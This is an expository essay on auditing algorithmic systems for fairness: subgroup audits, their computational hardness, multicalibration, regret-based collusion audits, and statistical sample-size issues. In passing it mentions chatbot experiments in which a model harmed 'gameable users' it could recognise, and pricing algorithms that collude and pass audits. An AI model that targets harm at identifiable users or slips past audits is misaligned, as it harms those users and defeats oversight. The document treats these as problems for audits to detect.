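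Kearns and colleagues weight disparities by subgroup size because rates measured in small groups are unreliable. In a sample of 5,000, a subgroup of 0.5% has about 25 members, and its measured acceptance rate could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low. Multiplying that error by the subgroup's share of the sample shrinks it to 0.1 points. Without such an adjustment, an audit of thousands of subgroups would return a long list of tiny ones that looked unfair by chance. Hsu and colleagues call the weighting a "concession" to this problem, and later methods make similar ones. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025), for example, deals only with preselected sets of subgroups that are not too small.

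Himmelreich and colleagues object that the concession lowers the standard for the people who may need it most. A group one-tenth the size of another may suffer ten times the disparity before the model fails the audit. They add that a group can be a small share of the data and still include many people, so the standard has the same flaw as New York's 2% rule.

Weighting by share can also discourage firms from collecting data on small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues imagine a model that scores 0.15 on a minority group and 0.85 overall, a gap of 0.70. If the group is 1% of the data, the gap times the share is 0.7%, and the model passes with *γ* at 1%. If the developer collects more data from the group until it makes up 20%, the product rises to 14% and the model fails, although it treats the group no worse than before. This objection is strong when the firm supplies the audit data. It is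 much weaker if the auditor samples real users or reweights the records to match them, because Kearns and colleagues define size as a share of the population, not of the data a firm has gathered.

Himmelreich and colleagues would instead require a minimum level of performance for every group, and base each group's test on its number of members. If the minimum accuracy is 70%, a group of 1,000 people fails when its measured accuracy is below 67%, whether it is half of the population or a thousandth. For smaller groups, the result depends more on the burden of proof. Sparse data help the developer if the auditor has to prove that the model is unfair, but hurt the developer if it has to prove that the model is fair, which gives it a reason to collect more. This standard is better for small subgroups than one weighted by share, but the basic calculation ignores the false alarms that come from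 testing many groups at once.

### Why auditing amounts to prediction

The worst subgroup can be hard to find even with enough data. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding it is equivalent to a machine learning problem called weak agnostic learning. Agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts labels nearly as well as the best rule in a class, even if no rule in the class is perfect. In the weak version, if some rule in the class clearly beats guessing, the learner only has to find one that also beats guessing, perhaps by a smaller margin. In an audit, the labels are the system's own decisions, and the learner tries to predict them from people's attributes.

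Suppose a system accepts half of all applicants, and that it accepts members of a subgroup of size *a* at a rate of 1/2 + *b*. Someone who knows only whether an applicant belongs to the subgroup predicts "accept" for members and "reject" for everyone else. For members, the prediction is right at a rate of 1/2 + *b*. Because the overall rate is one half, the extra acceptances among members mean extra rejections among the others, so the prediction is right for more than half of them too. The overall accuracy is

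*a*(1/2 + *b*) + (1 − *a*)(1/2 + *ab*/(1 − *a*)) = 1/2 + 2*ab*

The prediction's accuracy exceeds one half by exactly twice the subgroup's product, so a product of 5% gives a prediction that is right 60% of the time. If the system accepts members less often than others, the opposite prediction is equally accurate. In the race-and-sex example, predicting that the classifier rejects Black women and accepts everyone else is right 75% of the time.

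The equation also works in reverse. Suppose a statistician finds a rule that predicts the system's decisions from age, race and sex with 60% accuracy. The people it predicts will be accepted form a subgroup whose product must be 5%. If *γ* is below 5%, the rule is a certificate.

Most decisions are not split evenly. If 1% of answers are harmful, predicting "not harmful" every time is 99% accurate but identifies no harmed subgroup. Hsu and colleagues showed that, for any rate, the product is exactly half the difference between a prediction's accuracy and the accuracy it would have if subgroup membership and harm were unrelated. For subgroup A, predicting harm for members only is 99.5% accurate. If membership and harm were unrelated, it would be 98.51% accurate, and half the difference is 0.495%, as in the table. This second accuracy depends on the subgroup's size, so their method searches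 for the best prediction among subgroups of one size, then repeats the search for other sizes.

Auditors can therefore use ordinary machine learning to search for subgroups. Logistic regression, boosting and neural networks all learn rules that predict labels, and the equivalence holds for each dataset separately. If one of these methods predicts a system's decisions well on the audit data, the auditor has found a subgroup in that data.

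Auditing a rich class of subgroups is particularly helpful against an optimizer that concentrates harm, because the optimizer must have some way to tell people apart. In the favorite-color experiment with chatbots, a program that tried to predict harmful replies from everything in the notes would quickly find the fondness for red, as long as the auditor had the notes.

### Cases where no fast search works

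The equivalence also means that auditing is at least as hard as weak agnostic learning, which is intractable in the worst case for many classes. A fast algorithm that could audit any system would also solve learning problems that researchers believe to be intractable. Someone with such a problem could present its labels as the decisions of an imaginary system, run the audit and use the certificate to predict the labels.

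Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no auditing algorithm works on every population in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result covers subgroups defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes, by weighted sums compared with a threshold, and by polynomial versions of those sums.

An audit with few attributes can avoid this problem by checking every combination of them. A combination can require each attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, that makes about 387 million combinations, which a computer can check one by one. With 60 attributes, there are about 4 × 10²⁸, too many for any computer. A company that holds hundreds of facts about each customer has far too many combinations to check this way.

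Worst-case results may depend on contrived populations, so Hsu and colleagues asked whether auditing becomes easier when the attributes are independent and each follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. They considered subgroups called halfspaces. Each halfspace has a weight for every attribute and a threshold, and it includes everyone whose weighted attributes add up to more than the threshold.

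Their positive result concerns homogeneous halfspaces, whose boundary passes through the center of the population. For any fixed margin of error, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a subgroup of this kind whose deviation is within that margin of the largest. The degree of the polynomial rises steeply as the margin shrinks. With Gaussian data, a homogeneous halfspace contains exactly half the population, so the guarantee does not extend to small subgroups.

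For halfspaces with any threshold, Hsu and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, even with Gaussian data. The proof relies on the presumed difficulty of Learning With Errors, the problem of telling numbers that contain a hidden pattern from random ones, which cryptographers have used to build encryption schemes. Hsu and colleagues turn the hidden pattern into a system's decisions by picking a secret direction, cutting the population into thin parallel stripes across it, and having the system accept the people in every other stripe, with a little noise.

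The decisions look random to anyone who does not know the direction, but the system accepts members of a halfspace slightly more or less often than average if the halfspace's boundary is in the right place. An auditor who could find that halfspace could also solve Learning With Errors. The same is true of an auditor who could only tell whether an unfairly treated halfspace exists, so asking for just a yes or no does not make the task easier.

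The 2024 proof needed boundaries away from the center, which left open whether homogeneous halfspaces, whose boundaries pass through the center, were easier. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extended the hardness result to them. Its proof places the boundary at the center, at the edge of an accepted stripe. A normal distribution thins out away from its center, so each accepted stripe contains slightly more people than the rejected stripe just beyond it. The system therefore accepts slightly more than half the people on that side.

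If Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect this difference. Under the same assumption, no such algorithm can guarantee finding a subgroup whose product is at least 1/n^c of the largest, where n is the number of attributes, for any constant c. The 2024 algorithm is still valid because it runs in polynomial time only when the margin of error stays fixed. The new result covers margins that shrink as the number of attributes grows.

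These results describe how the difficulty grows with the number of attributes, so an auditor can't use them to determine whether a particular audit with 18 attributes is feasible. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce a striped system. But the example shows again how much an audit can miss when it checks only a restricted class of subgroups. The system accepts nearly everyone in the accepted stripes, which together contain about half the population, yet every halfspace looks almost perfectly fair.

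### The learner and the auditor

Certificates can also guide training. Kearns and colleagues set up a game between a learner, which chooses classifiers, and an auditor, which chooses subgroups. In each round, the learner adds the classifier that minimizes prediction errors plus penalties for unequal treatment of the subgroups the auditor has already named. The auditor then examines the mixture of all the classifiers so far and names the subgroup with the largest product. If that product is above *γ*, the learner's total includes a penalty for that subgroup in later rounds. The finished system picks a classifier at random from the mixture for each decision.

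A classifier that accepts everyone always meets the standard, so the hard part is meeting it without losing too much accuracy. Kearns and colleagues proved that a version of the game comes as close as desired to the most accurate fair mixture in polynomial time. But the proof assumes that both players can always find their best move, and finding the auditor's best move is intractable in the worst case.

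Polynomial-time algorithms are not always practical, either. For about 2,000 records, an accuracy of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 66 billion rounds. For their experiment, the researchers used a simpler version in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. Each round is fast, but this version is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

They tested it on the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 US communities by 122 features each. The task was to predict whether a community's rate of violent crime was in the top 30%. They treated 18 features as protected, including the racial makeup of the residents and the police, incomes by race, and the share of residents who did not speak English well. The auditor looked for halfspaces in these 18 features with unusual false positive rates, where a false positive is a community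 that the classifier wrongly labels as high-crime.

After 6,000 rounds most runs had settled down, and by 8,000 most had roughly converged. By varying *γ*, the researchers obtained a range of compromises:

| System | Error rate | Largest product the auditor found |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts lower crime | 30% | 0 |
| Fairest mixture | about 21% | 0 |
| Most accurate mixture | about 12% | 2.5% |

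Removing all the unfairness that the auditor could find halved the model's improvement over always predicting lower crime. A developer could also choose among many compromises that removed less of the unfairness and kept more of the improvement.

A product of 2.5% still allows large disparities. If a subgroup's low-crime communities make up 10% of the data, its false positive rate can differ from the average by up to 25 percentage points. If a subgroup has fewer than 50 low-crime communities, its rate can differ by any amount. Each record is also an average over the residents of a community, so the experiment cannot show how a classifier would treat individuals.

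The theory offers little assurance about these numbers. The researchers capped the auditor's penalties at 10, and with that cap their theorem allows the product to exceed *γ* by at least 10 percentage points, although the largest *γ* they tried was 2.9%. They also took their measurements on the same records they had used for training. The bound on sampling error contains an unspecified constant, and even if that constant were 1, the bound would be about 0.74 for this dataset, while no product can exceed 0.25. Kearns and colleagues expect systems to do much better on new data than such bounds suggest, but they did not test this in the experiment.

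In their follow-up paper, Kearns and colleagues ran the same game on four datasets with 396 to 2,053 records and 3 to 18 protected features. It usually converged, and on each dataset they could greatly reduce unfairness with a modest loss of accuracy. Those results also came from the training data. They are good evidence that the method can find and reduce differences in practice, but weaker evidence that the reductions would hold on new data.

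### When a search finds nothing

Anyone can check a certificate on new data, so how the auditor found it doesn't matter. But an answer of "fair" is only as reliable as the auditor's search. In the experiments, the auditor used linear regression, which fits the weighted sum of attributes that best predicts the decisions. Hsu and colleagues point out that this shortcut is not guaranteed, even in principle, to find an unfairly treated subgroup.

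The race-and-sex example shows how badly regression can fail. Neither an applicant's race nor their sex alone helps predict the decision. If the four combinations are exactly equal in number, the best regression on race and sex predicts 50% for everyone, so it picks out no subgroup. Yet "Black women" is a halfspace in those two attributes, with a product of 12.5%. In a real sample, slight imbalances might lead the regression to a certificate by luck. A more reliable remedy is to add the combination of race and sex as an attribute, or to check all pairs and triples of attributes directly before using a learning method to search for more complicated rules.

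An auditor could also search for a subgroup that breaks the standard with a mixed-integer solver, a program that looks for the best solution to a problem involving yes-or-no choices. Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers are fast partly because they use rounding and shortcuts, which can make them wrongly report that no such subgroup exists. Making solvers both fast and reliably correct when they report that there is no solution is still a research problem.

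In one narrow case, a search that finds nothing can certify fairness. Hsu and colleagues cite methods for testing whether data have the properties that their algorithm for homogeneous halfspaces needs. If the data pass and the algorithm finds no large deviation, the system is fair to every subgroup in that class, up to the chosen margin of error. For any other class, even a perfect search would give no information about subgroups outside that class, products below *γ* or attributes that the auditor lacks.

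Elsewhere, an auditor can at least measure how often the search misses something. One way is to copy the audit data, pick a random rule from the class, and change the decisions for the people it covers until the subgroup's product is, say, 2%. The auditor then runs the search on the altered copy and repeats the process with other rules. If the search finds 95 of 100 planted subgroups, a clean result on the real data is fairly strong evidence that they contain no similar subgroup. If it finds only 40, a clean result means little. The test is less informative about a firm that has arranged its decisions to defeat the search, because its subgroups would not be random.

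## Testing calibration and regret case by case

The subgroup standard of Kearns and colleagues compares each subgroup's treatment with the average, so it would flag a hospital risk score that is higher for older patients even if older patients fall ill more often. When an auditor knows how cases turned out, a better test is to compare the system's predictions with the outcomes or, if it sets prices, its profits with what other prices would have earned. Multicalibration and regret audits make these comparisons, and both sort cases by the system's output before averaging.

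### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Suppose a hospital predicts each patient's risk of a complication. Let *p*(*x*) be the predicted probability for a patient with attributes *x*, and let *y* be 1 if the complication occurs and 0 if it does not. The predictions are calibrated if, among all patients with a prediction of *v*, a share *v* have the complication:

E[*y* | *p*(*x*) = *v*] = *v* for every predicted value *v*

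Multiaccuracy compares averages within subgroups instead. For every subgroup *S* in a chosen class, the average prediction must be within a tolerance *α* of the actual frequency:

|E[*p*(*x*) − *y* | *x* in *S*]| ≤ *α*

Multicalibration requires approximate calibration inside every subgroup:

|E[*y* | *x* in *S*, *p*(*x*) = *v*] − *v*| ≤ *α* for every *S* and every *v*

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempt up to a fraction *α* of each subgroup from this last condition because some predicted values occur too rarely to check.

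Now suppose the hospital predicts a 10% risk for everyone, while the true risk is 48% in a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients and 8% elsewhere. The overall frequency is

0.05 × 48% + 0.95 × 8% = 10%

so the predictions are perfectly calibrated. They are also wrong by 38 percentage points in the subgroup and by 2 points for everyone else. If the hospital arranges follow-up visits for patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it visits nobody, although the subgroup suffers 24% of all complications.

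A multiaccuracy audit would find this error if the class included the subgroup. But the hospital could then predict 96% for a random half of the subgroup and 0% for the other half. The average would be 48%, as multiaccuracy requires, and half of these patients would still get no visit. Multicalibration rules this out, because 48% of the subgroup's members with a prediction of 0% have the complication.

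Unlike a test that compares error rates, multicalibration allows error rates to differ between groups whose risks differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts match how often it rained. But if a forecast above 50% counts as predicting rain, the false positive rate is 100% in the first city and 0% in the second.

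### Auditing and correcting in one procedure

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that repairs a predictor as it audits. It starts with a prediction of 50% for everyone, or with an existing model's predictions, and sorts people by prediction into narrow bands, say 10 points wide. For each combination of subgroup and band, it compares the members' average prediction with how often the outcome occurred among them. If the gap is too large, it shifts all of those members' predictions by the same amount to close it. It skips combinations that hold only a tiny part of the subgroup, and it keeps checking the subgroups in the class until no predictions need shifting. At the end, everyone in a band gets the band's average prediction.

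In the hospital example, the algorithm adds 38 points to the subgroup's predictions. The patients whose prediction is still 10% have an average risk of 8%, so if the tolerance is small enough, the algorithm subtracts 2 points from their predictions and stops.

To prove that the algorithm always stops, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues track the average squared gap between the predictions and the true risks. In the example, this average starts at 0.0076, and the first shift removes 0.05 × 0.38², or about 0.0072. Every shift removes at least some minimum amount, and the average cannot fall below zero, so the number of shifts is limited however many subgroups the class contains. With a tolerance of 10 points, bands of 10 points and no subgroup smaller than 5%, the proof still allows about 3.2 million shifts. Each pass through a rich class can also be slow, since finding a violation is as hard as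 agnostic learning.

The same argument shows that large corrections make a model more accurate overall, so a developer who wants accurate predictions has a reason to make them. The algorithm is therefore better suited to correcting harm caused by neglect than harm that benefits the developer.

Reusing the same data for every shift can make the algorithm overfit the sample, because each shift moves people between bands and what the algorithm checks next depends on what it found before. Drawing a new sample for every shift would take a lot of data. Instead, the algorithm submits its current average for a group and gets back either confirmation that the average is close enough or an estimate of the right value with noise deliberately added. This limits how much the answers reveal about any one record, and so how far the algorithm can overfit.

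### When corrections helped

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested whether such corrections improve real models. They ran correction algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups. They compared the results with those of isotonic regression, an older method that fits one rising curve from predictions to observed frequencies and applies it to everyone.

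The results for a US survey of medical spending are typical of the tabular data. The figures are calibration errors in the worst subgroup, where 0.1 means that predictions are off by roughly 10 points:

| Model | Uncorrected | Hébert-Johnson algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
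| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

The algorithm helped the three models that were badly calibrated to begin with and did not help the other three. It has the same result and the same accuracy, 83.5%, in every row, which suggests that the best setting used all the data for the correction step and none to train the original model. If so, the algorithm replaced the weak models more than it repaired them. A newer correction algorithm reduced the neural network's error to 0.076, but the difference was within the noise.

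Corrections helped more with larger text and image models. The Hébert-Johnson algorithm reduced the worst subgroup's error in five of six experiments, including from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects tumors in tissue images. Isotonic regression also helped in four of the six. On a dataset of online comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the Hébert-Johnson algorithm reduced it only to 0.043.

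Hansen and colleagues reasonably recommend trying the older methods first, because the newer ones need held-out data and hours of tuning. On a mortgage dataset, achieving the lowest worst-group error reduced the neural network's accuracy by about 2%. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the algorithms having to round predictions again at every step.

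But isotonic regression cannot fix the hospital example. It gives the same output to everyone with the same prediction, so all patients would stay at 10%. The experiments also checked only short lists of subgroups that the researchers had chosen, such as seniors or Black women. The results are good evidence that a well-calibrated model often treats familiar groups about equally well, but little evidence about a subgroup that nobody thought to list.

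Small subgroups remain a problem even when they are on the list. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted the people in a standard income dataset into groups with identical values for every attribute. Groups of 25 or fewer contained 37% of the non-white people and 9% of the white people. A correction based on so few outcomes may fit only noise. On three datasets, a decision tree, a neural network and a multicalibration method all made predictions that contradicted the evidence for many subgroups.

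### Measuring a violation

A regulator usually has to judge a predictor that someone else trained, and the verdict can depend on how error is measured. Many recent measures multiply each subgroup's error by its size, as Kearns and colleagues' standard does, so they can also pass large errors in small subgroups. Under the measure in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the hospital's 38-point error in a subgroup of 5% counts as 0.05 × 38, or 1.9 points, which passes a tolerance of 2 points. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) proposes weighting subgroups by their signal-to-noise ratio instead, so that large groups dominate the measure until their predictions are good.

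Multicalibration also takes more data than calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, halving the tolerated error takes about four times as much data for calibration and eight times as much for multicalibration, if the number of subgroups may grow as the tolerance shrinks. The known guarantee for the original multicalibration algorithm requires 128 times as much.

Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, found that measuring the error can be harder than training a good predictor. The auditor must find the subgroup with the largest total error, which is the sum of the gaps at every predicted value. Predictions may be too high at some values and too low at others, so the obvious method is to search the class of subgroups once for every combination of directions. Ten predicted values require 1,024 searches, and a hundred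 require about 10³⁰. Okoroafor proved that, under a standard assumption, no fast method can closely approximate the error for every class, even if a single search is quick.

Swap multicalibration is a stricter standard that is easier to check. It lets the auditor pick a different subgroup at each predicted value, which takes two searches per value, or 200 for a hundred values. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a system that passes the stricter test also passes the ordinary one. But the swap error can be many times larger, and estimating it takes more data. The stricter test still seems better for finding concentrated harm, because it identifies the subgroup and predicted value where each large gap occurs, so anyone can check the gap on new cases.

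Another natural measure is how much the predictions would have to change to become perfectly multicalibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues proved in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (2026) that no finite sample is always enough to determine this. In their example, three types of people are equally common and have true risks of 80%, 20% and 80%. The system predicts 50% for all of them, and the auditor checks two overlapping subgroups, types 1 and 2 together and types 2 and 3 together. The average risk in both subgroups is 50%, so the system is perfectly multicalibrated even though every prediction is wrong by 30 points.

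If the third type's risk were 80.001%, the only perfectly multicalibrated predictions would be the true risks, so the distance would jump from zero to about 30 points. No sample is large enough to detect every difference this small or smaller. Adding the overlap between the subgroups, which contains only type 2, as another subgroup removes the jump and exposes the error. This becomes impractical with many subgroups, because each one added can double the number of separate pieces.

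### Regret against one price and against each price

An auditor can estimate whether a seller could have earned more with another price, even though a price has no true value to match. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) builds an audit on this idea. In simulations, competing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, but US courts generally require evidence of an agreement to find collusion illegal.

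A colluding seller passes up chances to undercut its rival. In one of the paper's examples, two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and the sellers could collude at 0.60 and 0.66. The first seller earns about 0.160 per buyer under competition and 0.171 under collusion, but it would earn 0.177 if it alone cut its price to 0.52. Its regret under collusion is the extra 0.006 per buyer it could have earned by choosing that lower price.

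The simplest way to measure regret over many rounds compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price. Let *p*ₜ be the price in round *t* and *u*ₜ(*q*) the profit that a price *q* would have earned in that round. Over *T* rounds, this regret is the largest value, for any fixed *q*, of

(1/*T*) Σₜ [*u*ₜ(*q*) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

Hartline and colleagues use calibrated regret, which allows a different replacement for each price the seller chose. If *σ* is a rule that assigns a replacement to every price, calibrated regret is the largest value, for any *σ*, of

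(1/*T*) Σₜ [*u*ₜ(*σ*(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

Suppose a seller has three possible prices and plays A and B equally often:

| Rounds in which the seller plays | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The seller's own average is 1. No fixed price beats that, so the seller's regret against a single price is zero. But if the seller had played C whenever it played A, it would have earned 2 in half the rounds and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.5. Its calibrated regret is therefore 0.5. The overall average hides this missed profit because C does poorly in the rounds when the seller played B.

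Sellers can exploit an audit that measures only regret against fixed prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives an example of a market in which one seller uses a common kind of learning algorithm that keeps regret low against any fixed price. A rival can steer the algorithm into charging more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers profit, and both would pass the audit because they have almost no regret against a fixed price.

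### What a regret audit needs from the seller

The audit uses records from real sales instead of source code or simulated inputs, so a seller cannot pass just by behaving well in a test. The audit also needs no data from competitors. But the result applies only to the period in the records, and the same algorithm could fail in another market.

For each round, the seller supplies the price it charged, the demand it observed and the probability that its algorithm would choose each possible price. The auditor needs these probabilities to estimate what other prices would have earned. If the algorithm charges a price 5% of the time, for example, the auditor counts each observation at that price 20 times.

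This works only for prices that the seller sometimes charges, so the 2024 audit required the seller to give every price some chance of being charged in every round. The 2025 paper drops that requirement, since a seller may have innocent reasons for charging 2.99 and never 3.00. For a price the seller never charged, the auditor assumes the highest regret compatible with the data. A seller that competed fairly can therefore fail the audit if it has too little data to rule out large missed profits.

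The audit's main weakness is that profit depends on cost, which the auditor may not know. Suppose a seller sells 50 units at a price of 10 and could have sold 70 at a price of 8. If each unit costs 2, the seller earned 400 and could have earned 420, so it has regret. If each unit costs 4, the seller earned 300 and would have earned only 280 at the lower price. Any cost above 3 makes the high price look like the better choice.

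A seller passes Hartline and colleagues' audit if its regret is low for at least one cost in a plausible range. In the 2025 paper's simulations, algorithms that had settled on prices above the competitive level failed when the range was narrow and close to the true cost, but passed when it extended far beyond that cost. The researchers had hoped for a rule that makes failing the audit illegal without any inquiry into the particular market, but they concede that regulators may have to investigate which costs are reasonable. Price-cost tests for predatory pricing also depend on cost, but in those tests the firm benefits from understating it.

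### Accurate predictions and harmful actions

Calibration concerns whether predictions are accurate, not how they are used. In the chatbot experiments, the model harmed gameable users because it could recognize them, and a perfectly multicalibrated prediction of who is gameable would make recognizing them easier. Correcting the hospital's predictions helps patients only because the hospital uses those predictions to offer care. An insurer could use the same predictions to avoid the people most likely to need care.

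A calibration error does not prove that decisions are bad. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) constructs predictions that are off by at least 25 points on average across the whole population. For a wide range of goals, these predictions still support decisions roughly as good as those of any rule in a comparison class.

Low regret guarantees even less for customers. A seller that charges each customer the most that person will pay has no regret, because no other price would earn more. Hartline and colleagues intended this, because they count a seller that makes the best use of its information as competing. The audit can detect a seller that gives up profit to keep prices high, but it does not flag an optimizer that gains by overcharging people who never compare prices.

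Both audits also depend on what the records contain. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration cannot protect the qualified members of a disadvantaged community if membership in that community is the only recorded attribute. If past discrimination affected the recorded outcomes, accurate predictions will reproduce it.

A regret audit can miss a difference in the same way. In the example with three prices, C would earn an average of 0 in the rounds when the seller plays B. Suppose half of those rounds fall on weekends, when C would earn 2, and half on weekdays, when it would lose 2. Switching from B to C on weekends would raise the seller's overall average by 0.25, but an auditor whose records do not include the day would find no reason to replace B. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller can keep prices high and still pass by ignoring information that would have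 led it to charge less.

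## Sample sizes, many comparisons and rare harms

Searching subgroups and testing calibration both require enough audit data from the harmed people. If the data include too few of them, the auditor may see no harm. An auditor who examines many subgroups will also find some that look badly treated by chance.

### The chance of seeing no harm

Suppose a system harms members of one subgroup, of size *a*, at a rate *b*, and harms nobody else. A random test falls in the subgroup with probability *a* and then shows harm with probability *b*, so each test has a chance *ab* of revealing the problem. The chance that *n* independent tests all show no harm is

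(1 − *ab*)ⁿ

If a subgroup is 0.1% of the population and the system harms half of its members, an average of one test in 2,000 shows harm. An audit of 1,000 tests misses the harm 61% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful result, the auditor needs about 6,000 tests. In general, the auditor needs about 3/(*ab*) tests, where *a* is the subgroup's share of the population and *b* is the fraction of its members harmed, so a subgroup half the size takes twice as many.

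Five tests inside the subgroup are enough, since all five come out harmless only 3% of the time. But the auditor has to know which subgroup to test. Dividing the population into 1,000 subgroups of this size and testing each five times takes 5,000 tests, nearly as many as the random audit. Targeted testing saves effort only if the auditor can rule out most of the subgroups beforehand.

Finding one harmful answer also doesn't identify the subgroup. A random sample of 6,000 contains about six of its members, and the system harms about three of them. Three people share many attributes by coincidence. If the system also harms 1% of everyone else, the sample contains about 60 other harmful answers, and the three do not stand out. To measure the subgroup's own harm rate to within 10 percentage points, the auditor needs about 100 of its members, which takes about 100,000 random tests.

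If the test set leaves out the subgroup, its *a* is zero and the chance of a miss is 100% for any *n*. The public benchmarks in the chatbot experiments had this problem because none of their prompts contained notes about the user.

### Subgroups too small to judge

Even when the auditor knows which subgroup to check, it may have too few members for a statistically significant result. Suppose a system rejects half of all applicants, including all four members of a small subgroup. All four would be rejected by chance one time in 16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. With five members, the chance falls to one in 32, or about 3%. If the system rejects 80% of all applicants, a subgroup needs at least 14 members before rejecting all of them counts as significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this boundary for different subgroup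 sizes and overall rejection rates.

Audits need more people to detect smaller gaps. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a planted gap of 15 percentage points was statistically significant in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup without a significant gap as unresolved and reporting the smallest gap that the audit could have detected. If an auditor suspects harm in a subgroup too small to test, it suggests examining the decision procedure, the features it uses and documented practice instead.

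*KAISEN* (2026), an audit framework for clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and reports how likely the audit was to detect a given difference. This is more informative than New York's 2% rule, which lets an auditor omit a category's impact ratio without saying whether there was enough data to estimate it reliably.

### False alarms from many comparisons

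A test at the 5% level wrongly flags up to one fair subgroup in 20. Himmelreich and colleagues counted 2,592 combinations of attributes that a European audit might cover. Testing each at that level could flag about 130 combinations in a system that treated everyone alike. Some search tools make this worse. In simulations reported in *FairTree* (2026), the existing tool SliceLine could detect real differences between groups when tuned to do so, but with "severely inflated false-positive rates".

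The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 2,592 subgroups, the threshold for each test would fall from 5% to about 0.002%. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given gap, the auditor would then need about four times as many people in each subgroup. This correction is often stricter than necessary, because subgroups overlap and their tests therefore share some of the risk of error. For example, a chance excess of harm among women over sixty also raises the figure for all women.

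### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a less wasteful correction. For every subgroup in a class, they calculate a bound on how far the system's performance departs from a target, such as the average false positive rate. All the bounds are correct at once with a chosen probability, say 95%. An auditor can therefore look through the data, pick the subgroup that seems worst and still trust its bound.

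They find the margin of error with the bootstrap, a method that imitates sampling error by redrawing the data:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit records, with replacement, so that some records appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every subgroup, calculate how far its result in the new sample differs from its result in the original data.
3. Scale these differences to allow for subgroup size, and record the largest.
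4. Repeat several hundred times, and take the value *t* that the largest difference stays below in 95% of the samples.

Because *t* covers the largest error in any subgroup, it covers the others too. The bootstrap also accounts for overlap, since people who belong to several subgroups enter or leave all of them together. Cherian and Candès proved that the probability that all the bounds are correct approaches the chosen level as the sample grows, even for some infinite classes of subgroups.

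The bounds are much weaker for very small subgroups. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, the margin for a subgroup of size *a* is

*tσ* × max(*a*, *p*)^(3/2) / *a*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the results over the whole sample and *p* is a cutoff, which they set at 1% in their experiments. Above the cutoff, the margin is *tσ*/√*a*, so it grows at the usual rate as subgroups get smaller. Below the cutoff it grows much faster. A subgroup of 0.1% gets a margin 100 times as wide as a subgroup of 1%, although sampling error alone would make it only about three times as wide. The adjustment serves the same purpose as Kearns and colleagues' weighting by size.

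In one simulation, the researchers aimed for all the bounds to be correct in 90% of trials. With 100 records, the bounds were all correct in 84% of trials and certified only 15% of the subgroups that met the standard. With 1,600 records, these figures rose to 88% and 74%. The guarantee is therefore only approximate in small samples, though the more common problem is that the auditor cannot certify subgroups that the system treats well.

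### Flagging with a tolerable share of mistakes

Wrongly certifying a subgroup as safe is usually worse than wrongly flagging it for investigation, so Cherian and Candès use a weaker guarantee for flags. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor calculates a p-value for each subgroup, meaning the chance of a result at least this bad if the subgroup met the standard, and ranks the subgroups from lowest p-value to highest. With 50 subgroups and a limit of 10%, the threshold is 0.2% for the lowest p-value, 0.4% for the next, and so on. The auditor finds the last subgroup in the ranking that meets its threshold, then flags it and every subgroup ranked before it.

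Cherian and Candès proved that this works in large samples if either the subgroups do not overlap or the outcome is yes or no, as long as the target is known and no subgroup is vanishingly small. On California census data, with samples of 100 to 3,200 people, at most 4.5% of flags were wrong on average, below the 10% limit.

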